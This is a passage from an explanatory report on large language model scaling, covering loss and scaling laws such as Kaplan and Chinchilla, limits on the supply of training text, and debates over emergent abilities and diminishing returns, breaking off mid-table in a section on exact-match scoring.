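# Unexpected abilities in large language models, and whether the returns to scale have levelled off

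## What is being scaled, and what counts as a surprise or a plateau

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, a small piece at a time. ChatGPT runs on models built by the American company OpenAI; Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek build rival models. Since about 2020, these developers have improved their models largely by scaling, which means building bigger models, training them on more text and using more computing power. One argument about scaling concerns abilities, such as writing working software, that appeared in large models although no programmer had put them there. Another concerns whether further scaling still improves models enough to justify its price. Both arguments easily become muddled because people use "emergent", "returns" and "plateau" to mean several different things.

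### How developers make a language model

Developers begin with a very large collection of web pages, books, articles and computer code. Software cuts this text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model is a huge mathematical function, and its parameters are the numbers in it that training can adjust, which start out random. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually comes next more probable. Pretraining repeats this step across trillions of tokens.

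Loss is the measure of error. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p(token | all tokens before it),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on it; at one in ten the loss is 2.30, and at certainty it is zero. Researchers usually measure loss on text that they held back from training, since memorising would otherwise look like skill.

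The formula has no terms for grammar, arithmetic or facts about France. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed" because programmers specify how the model learns from data, then test it to find out what it has learned.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers address this with post-training. They first train the model on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards attempts that score well. The scores can come indirectly from people. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the usual method, in which people rank model outputs, a separate "reward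 model" learns to imitate the rankings, and developers use its scores to train the language model. In mathematics and programming, a simple checker can score attempts instead, by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, calls this variant reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

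Using a trained model is called inference. The model generates its answer token by token, and newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

Developers keep the proportions of these stages secret for most commercial models, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes them for its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 32 billion parameters. Its main pretraining run covered 5.5 trillion tokens, followed by a stage on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question-answering, and another of the same size on long documents. These three stages took about 47 days on a cluster that eventually used 1,024 specialised chips, and post-training took about nine more days. At $2 per chip-hour, the total cost was $2.75 million, excluding research into methods. Leading commercial systems cost hundreds of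 millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### The quantities that developers can increase

The four quantities that matter are parameters, training tokens, training compute and inference compute. Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token, so doubling both parameters and tokens quadruples the compute.

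Many recent models use only some of their parameters at a time, so their total and active parameter counts differ. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens. Applied to active parameters only, the rule of thumb gives roughly 10²⁵ operations, about nine times the figure for Olmo 3. But the DeepSeek model has fifty times as many total parameters as Olmo 3, so "ten times larger" means little unless the writer specifies which quantity grew.

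The four quantities can also substitute for one another. For a fixed training budget, developers long treated about 20 tokens per parameter as the best ratio. But a smaller model is cheaper to run, so a developer who expects heavy use can train one on far more text than that ratio recommends, which costs more in training but makes each answer cheaper. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that recent production systems use hundreds or even thousands of tokens per parameter. The ratio for Olmo 3 is about 170. Inference compute can also replace some model size. Users of the DeepSeek models can choose how much reasoning effort to pay for, and on reasoning tasks a smaller model with a larger thinking budget may perform as well as a bigger one.

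A developer pays for training once, though, and for inference every time the model is used. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that selling more answers lowers the training cost per answer but not the inference cost. If a new model needs ten times the compute per question, answering a million questions costs ten times as much as before.

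Inference spending can rise because a model thinks longer about the same task or because it takes on larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from raising the model's cost as a fraction of what a human would cost for the same task. If a model spends $1 on a task that would cost $100 with human labour, and its successor spends $10 on a task that would cost $1,000, spending per task has grown tenfold but is still 1% of the human cost.

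Researchers also improve training methods and data from one model to the next, which reduces the compute needed to reach the same performance. Improvement over time therefore doesn't measure the effect of scale alone.

### Two kinds of surprise

An ability can be surprising because nobody designed it or trained the model for it directly, or because the people who tried to forecast it got it wrong. An ability can be surprising in one of these senses without being surprising in the other.

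OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an ability that the company forecast even though nobody had written it into the model. HumanEval is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models. It requires the model to write Python functions, and the pass rate is the share that work. Training a model to predict the next token rewards probable text, whether or not it runs as a program. OpenAI still correctly predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a subset of the problems by extrapolating from models with up to 1,000 times less compute.

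The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, provides the opposite case. In July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of its six problems, enough for a gold medal. The developers had aimed for this ability, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the systems as specialised for mathematical problem-solving. Forecasters had still thought the result unlikely. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (generalists with a strong forecasting record) gave it a probability of 2.3%, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

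Whether an ability was "trained for directly" is a matter of degree. The news article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, on security tasks, and that its security skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous action. This side effect is hardly mysterious, since anyone who can write and debug programs is some way towards finding the security holes in them. The same doubt applies to GPT-4's skill with Python, given how much code there is on the web. Pretraining also targets particular abilities more than it once did. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put worked instructions and reasoning traces into the text of a late pretraining stage, to prepare the model for the training that followed. It is therefore useful to ask how far an ability is from anything in the training data and the rewarded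 tasks.

Researchers sometimes call an ability "emergent" if it came from training rather than from a programmer's design. They also use the word more narrowly, only for abilities that appear abruptly as models grow, though they dispute this use.

### Four kinds of return

Returns to scale in this field can mean at least four different things. The most exactly measurable is lower loss per unit of compute, but customers don't ask for lower loss. The second is a higher task score per unit of compute, which means more benchmark questions answered correctly or longer jobs completed. A benchmark score is closer to what people want from a model, but it is still an imperfect measure, because a test leaves out much of the messiness of real work and a model may have seen the test questions during training.

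For the developer and its investors, the return is revenue per dollar invested. Several links connect compute to revenue, and any of them can weaken or break. Ord lists some of them in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), an online exchange with readers: how much intelligence the compute buys, how useful more intelligence is to people, how competitors affect prices, and whether there are still new customers to find. He also suspects that the causation may run the other way, with growing revenue determining how much compute a company can afford.

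The last kind of return is the benefit to users in time saved or better work, minus the price and the hours spent checking the output. Developers' revenue can understate or overstate this benefit. If competition drives the price of a good model towards its running cost, users gain a great deal while developers earn little. If a firm buys subscriptions that its staff hardly use, the developer earns revenue with almost no benefit to users.

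So poor returns of one kind do not imply poor returns of another. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) argues that extra resources may raise technical scores only a little while greatly raising the money those scores bring in. For example, if ten times the compute raises a model's accuracy on a clerical task from 90% to 99%, the score rises by only nine points, but an office may then be able to check a sample of documents instead of every one. Whether real tasks behave like this is an open question. Ben West, a participant in the thread with Tremlett and Ord, describes the pessimistic alternative, in which human labour has a constant hourly wage. A model that can do a job twice as long is then worth exactly twice as much, which cannot cover compute costs that more than double. He finds that assumption too simple.

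### Diminishing returns and plateaus

The marginal return is what the next unit of spending adds. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer spends in steps of $100 million and tests the model after each one.

| Total spent ($ million) | Test score | Points added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | – |
| 200 | 58 | 8 |
| 300 | 62 | 4 |
| 400 | 64 | 2 |
| 500 | 65 | 1 |

The score rises throughout, and each model is the best so far, but returns are diminishing because each step adds less than the one before. The average hides this decline, because the developer gained 13 points per $100 million over the whole $500 million but only one point from the last $100 million. A plateau is a marginal return close to zero, such as a score of 65.1 after the next step. Distinguishing a plateau from ordinary diminishing returns requires knowing how much the score varies between repeated tests.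 If it varies by a point either way, even the step from 64 to 65 may be noise. A score that flattens near 100 is also weak evidence of a plateau, because the test may simply have run out of hard questions.

Diminishing returns need not lead to a ceiling. In the table, each gain is half the last, and gains that keep halving can never take the score past 66. If instead every tenfold increase in compute adds five points, returns still diminish severely, since going from 1 unit to 10 adds five points for 9 extra units, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds the same five points for 900. But the score can keep rising until it reaches the top of the test. On a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each step multiplies compute by ten, this relationship appears as a reassuring straight line, which is why Forethought objects to such charts. It distinguishes progress per year, which can be impressive,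 from progress per unit of resource, which can be dismal at the same time.

The growth rate of compute budgets connects the two. If a score rises five points with each tenfold increase in compute, a developer that multiplies its compute by ten every year gains five points a year. If it can only triple its compute each year, it gains about 2.4. Yearly progress would then fall by about half, although the relationship between compute and score had not changed.

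Ord makes a similar distinction when examining claims that scaling has "stalled". He separates three things: the scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating loss to model size, data or compute; the yearly growth in the compute developers use to pretrain their leading models; and the practical value of each tenfold increase in compute. The laws could hold perfectly even if pretraining compute grew more slowly or each tenfold increase became less useful, for instance because the remaining improvement in prediction concerned text that few people need predicted. In the thread with Tremlett, Ord says he is broadly neutral on whether the laws will continue to hold, but he still expects the practical gains from adding chips to fade, a forecast that falling loss alone would not refute.

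A plateau may also affect only one input. Pretraining gains could level off while RL or longer reasoning still improves performance. If new kinds of scaling keep arriving in time, overall performance can keep rising even though the gains from each one eventually flatten.

### Which evidence bears on what

To tell whether an ability arose without direct training, researchers need to know what data the model was trained on and which tasks it was rewarded for. Outsiders can investigate this for a fully documented model such as Olmo 3, but seldom for a commercial one. Experiments on small models also help, because the experimenter controls the training. Judging whether an ability was unexpected requires forecasts that people wrote down, with dates and probabilities, before the result.

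Researchers can measure returns in loss by comparing training runs that differ in size and little else. They can measure returns in task scores from benchmark results, provided that somebody recorded the compute or money used. A chart of the best score each year can show that models are improving, but it mixes larger budgets with better methods, so it can't show what the improvement cost or how much of it came from scale. Revenue per dollar invested can be worked out from company accounts by comparing sales with capital spending and running costs. Measuring gains to users requires trials that compare people working with and without the systems, then surveys of firms, and finally national statistics on output and employment, where any effect of language models has to be separated from everything else that happened in the same years.

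## Training experiments that measure prediction error

To measure how loss falls with scale, researchers train the same kind of model many times, changing little except its size and the amount of training text. Most of these models are small and cheap to train. Researchers fit a curve to the losses and extend it to predict the loss of a model too expensive to train more than once.

Researchers usually fix a compute budget and train perhaps seven models of different sizes, each with that budget. A model half the size can train on twice as much text. When they plot loss against size, the points form a U-shaped curve. Models on the left are too small to capture the patterns in the text, models on the right have trained on too little of it, and the lowest point marks the best size for that budget. Researchers repeat this at several budgets and draw a line through the lowest points to forecast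 the best size, and the loss, for a budget that nobody has tried yet.

### Three studies between 2017 and 2022

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) was an early large study from the Chinese company Baidu. The researchers cut training sets into portions, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the best model for each. They did this for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using about 50 years of processor time. In all four fields the error followed a power law, meaning that every doubling of the data multiplied the error by the same factor.

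Hestness and colleagues found that prediction error fell more slowly with added data than theory suggested. In theory, four times the data should at least halve the error, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.5 or more. For models that predict words, the measured exponent was only about 0.066. At that rate, doubling the data reduces the error by about 4%, and halving the error takes roughly 39,000 times as much data. Changing the network design moved the curve of error against data up or down but hardly changed its slope. The researchers also expected each curve to flatten eventually at an "irreducible" error, though none of their real tasks had reached that point.

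In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured how prediction error, or loss, changes with scale in the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They varied the parameter count from 768 to 1.5 billion and the data from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, along with the network's depth and width, which mattered very little. Loss followed a power law in each of parameters, data and compute, as long as neither of the other two limited performance. Doubling the parameters lowered loss by about 5%.

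"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that larger models learned more from each token. It therefore recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens, less than two per parameter.

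In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded that the large language models of the time were much too big for the amount of text they were trained on. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate how best to split compute between model size and training text. By all three estimates, the two should grow roughly equally, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times larger. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with fewer parameters (70 billion) and more text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and its smaller size meant it needed less compute to run.

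### Why the last two disagreed

Both teams fitted the best model size N as a power of compute C, so that N ∝ C^a. Kaplan and colleagues estimated a at 0.73, and Hoffmann and colleagues at about 0.5. If compute increases ten-thousandfold, the best model size grows more than 800 times under the first estimate and 100 times under the second, so the disagreement cost developers a substantial amount of money.

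Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and which developers usually lower during a run. The earlier team had used one long schedule for every run, so short runs ended before the rate had come down, and their losses were higher than they needed to be. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found that this explained very little of the discrepancy. They reproduced the 2020 method and then corrected one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. On one set of web text, the exponent changed as follows.

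| Experimental set-up | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| The 2020 method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and learning rate for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The starting figure is above 0.73 because the 2020 team's estimate was 0.88 before they adjusted it. The learning rate rises from zero during an opening phase called the warm-up. This phase had a fixed length, which was so long that small models reached their best point before it ended. The decay schedule accounts for only 0.03 of the change, and the final set-up agrees with Chinchilla without any decay.

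Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute the discrepancy mainly to how the 2020 team counted parameters. That team left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers the network can process and make up a much larger share of tiny models than of large ones. When Pearce and Song applied the older counting method to the Chinchilla results and looked only at small models, they got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. The two explanations differ in emphasis, but in both, an accounting choice that mattered only in small models skewed the fitted line, and extrapolation extended the error to models costing millions. Both also support the later Chinchilla result, the source of the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives.

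### The Chinchilla formula, worked through

The third of Chinchilla's three estimates came from a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the error that even an ideal predictor would make. For example, many names could follow "My neighbour's cat is called", and no amount of training can determine which one comes next. A/N^α is the error added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the error added by the limited amount of training text. Scaling can remove only these last two terms, which together make up the reducible loss.

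Hoffmann and colleagues fitted E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters. Raising that number to the power 0.3392 gives about 4,770, and dividing 406.4 by the result gives 0.085. The same steps for its 1.4 trillion training tokens, using B and β, give 0.142. The table repeats the calculation with parameters and tokens both multiplied by 10, and with both multiplied by 100.

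| | Chinchilla | Both × 10 | Both × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 700 billion | 7 trillion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion | 140 trillion |
| Compute (operations) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 5.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Size penalty, A/N^α | 0.085 | 0.039 | 0.018 |
| Data penalty, B/D^β | 0.142 | 0.074 | 0.038 |
| Reducible loss | 0.227 | 0.113 | 0.056 |
| Total loss | 1.921 | 1.806 | 1.750 |

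The reducible loss halves at each step, while the compute rises a hundredfold because both of its factors rise tenfold. The first step lowers the total loss by 0.115 and the second by 0.057, so each extra operation in the second step lowers the loss by about 1/200 as much as in the first. These losses correspond to the model giving the correct next token a typical (geometric average) probability of 14.6%, then 16.4%, then 17.4%. With these constants, that probability could never pass 18.4%.

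The constants turned out to be wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication by the research institute Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the original data points from the position and colour of the dots on a published chart. Fitting these points gives E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. The Chinchilla team confirmed that its original fitting program had stopped too early. The program had also produced error margins so narrow that justifying them would have required some 600,000 training runs. The original paper added to the error by rounding β to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens.

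For developers, the main change is to the best ratio of training tokens to model parameters. The old constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with the 20 used to train Chinchilla. The new constants imply about 20. In the worked example, the three losses become 1.974, 1.886 and 1.848. The pattern of returns is the same, but the reducible part of the loss starts about a third smaller, because the floor is higher, and shrinks slightly faster, to 44% of its previous value at each step.

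### Diminishing returns were in the forecast

In November 2024 Bloomberg reported that an unreleased OpenAI model, known internally as Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes. The economist Scott Sumner, writing on Econlib, linked the report to his view that language models face severe diminishing returns to data. He argued that a student who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks would not know ten times as much after reading a hundred more.

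Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who has followed scaling for years, replied under the post that this was true and that everyone in the field should already have known it. He said returns had diminished from the start, and developers had been using the power laws that describe the decline to design their models. In *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* he defines diminishing returns more strictly, as results worse than an extrapolation of the known laws. By this definition, a larger model whose loss was clearly above the fitted curve would be evidence that scaling has failed, but the drop from 0.115 to 0.057 in the worked example is not.

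Branwen's reply also lists what the rumours about Orion could have meant. The training run might have had a technical fault. The model might have received only ten times GPT-4's compute, when earlier generations had each received about a hundred times their predecessor's. It might have predicted text as well as expected while its test scores stalled, or its scores might have risen while users were unimpressed. Only a model that had trained properly and still predicted text worse than expected would count against the scaling laws, and the press reports were too vague to show whether this had happened.

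The test is a good one, but outsiders can seldom apply it. They would need the model's size, token count and loss, measured on the same text, tokenized the same way, as in the original fit. Developers of leading models rarely release these figures. The result can also depend on which fitted curve one uses. Suppose a model with 7 trillion parameters, trained on 140 trillion tokens, reached a loss of 1.80. That would be worse than the original Chinchilla forecast of 1.750 but better than the corrected forecast of 1.848.

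The correct form of the formula is also unsettled. Chinchilla's version adds separate penalties for size and data, whereas the 2020 law made them interact. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of both and roughly halves Chinchilla's prediction error within the range of one large collection of training runs, though its advantage almost vanishes on that collection's farthest extrapolations. A small prediction error could therefore come from a flaw in the formula rather than a break in the trend. A visible bend is also weak evidence of a break, because any law with an irreducible minimum loss bends on a logarithmic chart as the loss approaches that minimum. Porian and colleagues saw some curvature in their results but still found them fairly consistent with a power law that includes such a minimum.

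### The supply of human-written text

The calculation above assumes that developers can always find more text. If they had only the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla, increasing the model's size would not reduce the data penalty of 0.142. With the original constants, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.836, which is higher than the loss from increasing both model size and training data tenfold.

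*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated with figures for 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the supply of text. It estimates that Google indexes about 250 billion web pages, with some 7,000 bytes of plain text each. Allowing for the uncertainty in every figure, this comes to about 510 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Much of that text is poor, but the researchers judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without hurting the model much. They also judged that training on the remaining text repeatedly could be equivalent to having up to five times as much of it. These adjustments give an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens.

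The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues projected that a single training run would use the whole stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. If developers trained smaller models on more than the recommended 20 tokens per parameter, they would reach that point about a year sooner. Paying people to write more would be impractical, since ten million people typing full time would add about 70 trillion words a year at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

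#### Reading the same text again

The easiest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text more than once. According to Villalobos and colleagues, experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that repeating data, or adding computer code, could make up for a cut of as much as 75% in the amount of text. Each further pass adds less than the one before. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes a limit on the effective amount of data, however many passes are made.

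Too many passes over the same data can make a model worse. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on a fixed set of 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. With the standard method, more passes first lowered the loss and then raised it, because the models began to memorise the training text. Making the models bigger also helped only up to a point, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

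Two changes made extra compute useful again. The first was to raise weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising, to about 30 times its usual strength. Loss then kept falling as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. The second was to train several models independently and average their predictions, which lowered the limit to 3.27. The researchers estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination of the two changes. They also trained a single small model to imitate a group of eight, which kept 83% of the group's gain without the compute needed to run all eight. However, the experiments used 200 million tokens, 7,000 times fewer than Chinchilla was trained on, and the claim that the savings persist with larger datasets is an extrapolation.

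#### Text written by models

Developers can also train on synthetic data, meaning text that a model has generated. There is plenty of it, as OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by 2024, but its quality is harder to ensure. Villalobos and colleagues note that models trained repeatedly on model output tend to drift towards uniform and unrealistic text, though mixing in human writing reduces the problem. Synthetic data has worked best where a program can check the output, as it can in mathematics, programming and games but not in essay writing. This is probably because discarding wrong answers adds information that the generating model didn't reliably have.

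Synthetic text can also be made by rephrasing existing text. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 85 models on each of three datasets, one of which mixed web pages with machine-written rephrasings of them. Loss fell smoothly with compute on all three. However, the largest training runs used 10²⁰ operations, far too few to show what happens when fresh text runs out.

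#### Whether the limit binds yet

Recent research assumes that a data shortage is coming. Kim and colleagues cite growth of 3% a year in web text and a fourfold yearly increase in pretraining compute. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) starts from a fixed supply of text and unlimited compute. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) calls data "the true limiting factor" and reports that it is already acutely scarce in mathematics, medicine, high-quality code and languages other than English.

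The position is less clear for general web text. DeepSeek's largest 2026 model was trained on 33 trillion tokens. If 10% to 40% of the indexed web is usable, a single pass over the usable part would supply 51 to 204 trillion tokens, or about one and a half to six times as many. At the earlier growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, training sets would reach that size in about six months to two years. The comparison is rough, because training counts can include repeated and synthetic text and the size of the web is so uncertain. Still, it suggests that the period in which developers could always use more compute to train on more fresh text is nearly over. None of these studies shows that a leading model has already done worse for lack of text, and the work on repetition gives some reason to expect a gradual loss of efficiency rather than a sudden stop.

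### What an average leaves out

Even a perfect loss forecast would be little help in predicting what a model can do, because loss is an average over every token. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a model learns arithmetic, raising the probability it gives those answers from 1% to 99%. Its average loss falls by only about 0.0005, compared with the step of 0.057 in the worked example. A step of that size could come from more than a hundred such skills, or from no new skills and slightly better prediction of things like commas.

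Held and colleagues broke down the average loss and found that its components fell at different rates. In the models trained partly on rephrased text, a hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss on science and mathematics questions from 2.45 to 1.56. The loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to about 1.61, nearly closing the gap. National varieties of English did not all catch up in this way. Models improved faster on the varieties of countries with more English speakers online. The researchers could also predict accuracy on MMLU from loss, but only with a second curve fitted to the scores of existing models. Researchers have to test a larger model on tasks to find out which abilities it has gained.

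## Task scores of small and large models

OpenAI's GPT-3 was the first well-known case of a large model having a skill that smaller ones lacked. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) compared eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. They tested the models on sums, word puzzles and many other tasks without further training. They mainly used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains several solved examples followed by a new problem, and the model continues the text. A one-shot prompt contains a single example, and a zero-shot prompt only describes the task.

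### Arithmetic and word puzzles in GPT-3

For each kind of sum, the researchers generated 2,000 random problems and counted an answer only if it was exactly right. These are the few-shot scores of the two largest models.

| Task | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about 50% | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | about 50% | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | under 10% | 80.2% |
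| Three-digit subtraction | under 10% | 94.2% |
| Two-digit multiplication | under 10% | 29.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 9–10% |

GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. The researchers searched its training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. They found two of the subtraction problems. Its mistakes, such as failing to carry a one, also looked like errors in a real calculation. But it hadn't learned a fully general method either, since its scores dropped with every extra digit. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier experiments, reports that models' arithmetic scores correlate closely with how often the numbers appear in large collections of text.

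GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from the examples in its prompt. In one puzzle, Brown and colleagues inserted a random space or punctuation mark between each letter of a word and asked for the original. The full model succeeded 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and about 67% with a hundred. Larger models made better use of the examples. The researchers thought such artificial puzzles were unlikely to be in the training text, though they couldn't confirm this. But on most of the word puzzles, scores rose smoothly with model size, and no model could read a word spelled backwards. Scores therefore rose abruptly on only some tasks, even within one family of models.

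### The 2022 list of emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected cases like GPT-3's arithmetic from earlier studies. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores stay near the level of random guessing as training compute increases, then climb well above it past some point. They say nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

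Several of their cases come from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that range from arithmetic to naming a film from a row of emojis. Anyone could submit a task. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), the organisers wanted to estimate what future models could do and worried that models were outgrowing older benchmarks too quickly. On BIG-bench's arithmetic task, GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute before their scores rose sharply. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in answering questions in Persian, unscrambling words and converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

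The table gives a selection of their thresholds, meaning the smallest model in each family that showed the ability or benefited from the technique.

| Ability or technique | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
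| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Step-by-step prompting on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Training to follow instructions | FLAN | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
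| Written working for eight-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

A model can reach a threshold in this table and still get most answers wrong. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model counts as able to do three-digit arithmetic, although Brown and colleagues found that it got fewer than one in ten such sums right. It qualifies because a random guess is almost never right, so even a few per cent is well above chance.

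The thresholds also depend on training. Wei and colleagues say that better data might allow an ability to appear in a smaller model. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, is less than half the size of GPT-3 but was trained on far more text, and it scored above chance on MMLU.

Early failures can also be a poor guide to how larger models will score. On the test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance with a one-shot prompt. Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was the model's design or its training to predict the next token, and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM kept the same basic approach, and its score rose well above chance between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters.

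#### Step-by-step prompting

Wei and colleagues call a technique emergent if it helps large models but has no benefit for small ones or harms them. Their best-known case is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the prompt include the intermediate steps of a solution. On maths word problems, it beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with around 10²³ operations or more, which corresponds to roughly 100 billion parameters.

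The result applies to models that nobody had trained to reason in writing. When other researchers trained LaMDA models to write out their working for eight-digit addition, the working began to help at 40 million parameters. Developers now train even models well below 100 billion parameters, such as Olmo 3, to reason in writing, so the 2022 threshold is a poor guide to which current models benefit from it.

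### Scores that fall before they rise

Developers train models to follow instructions by showing them many tasks phrased as instructions, in the hope that the models will handle new ones. In the experiments that Wei and colleagues describe, this training lowered the scores of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and raised scores only at around 68 billion. A team that tried the technique only on small models would have had good reason to abandon it. Another group soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design, so size was not the only factor.

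A model that has learned half of a task can also look worse than one that has learned none of it. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) asked models of the GPT-3 family who the first and second presidents of the United States were. Tiny models gave the correct names almost no probability. Larger ones had learned to answer with a president's name, but put most of their probability on George Washington for both questions. Only even larger models answered both correctly.

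On the question about the second president, confidence in the wrong answer rose with model size and later fell. A test that penalised confident mistakes could therefore show medium-sized models doing worse than tiny ones. But the loss on the correct answer improved smoothly as models grew, so the apparent setback would depend on how the researchers scored the answers.

The choice of questions can have a similar effect. TruthfulQA selected questions that GPT-3 models got wrong, and no GPT-3 model of any size beat chance on them. The largest Gopher model, which was not used to select the questions, scored more than 20% above chance.

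### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many reported jumps come from the researchers' choice of score. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, earns the point with probability p¹⁰.

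| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens in ten | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

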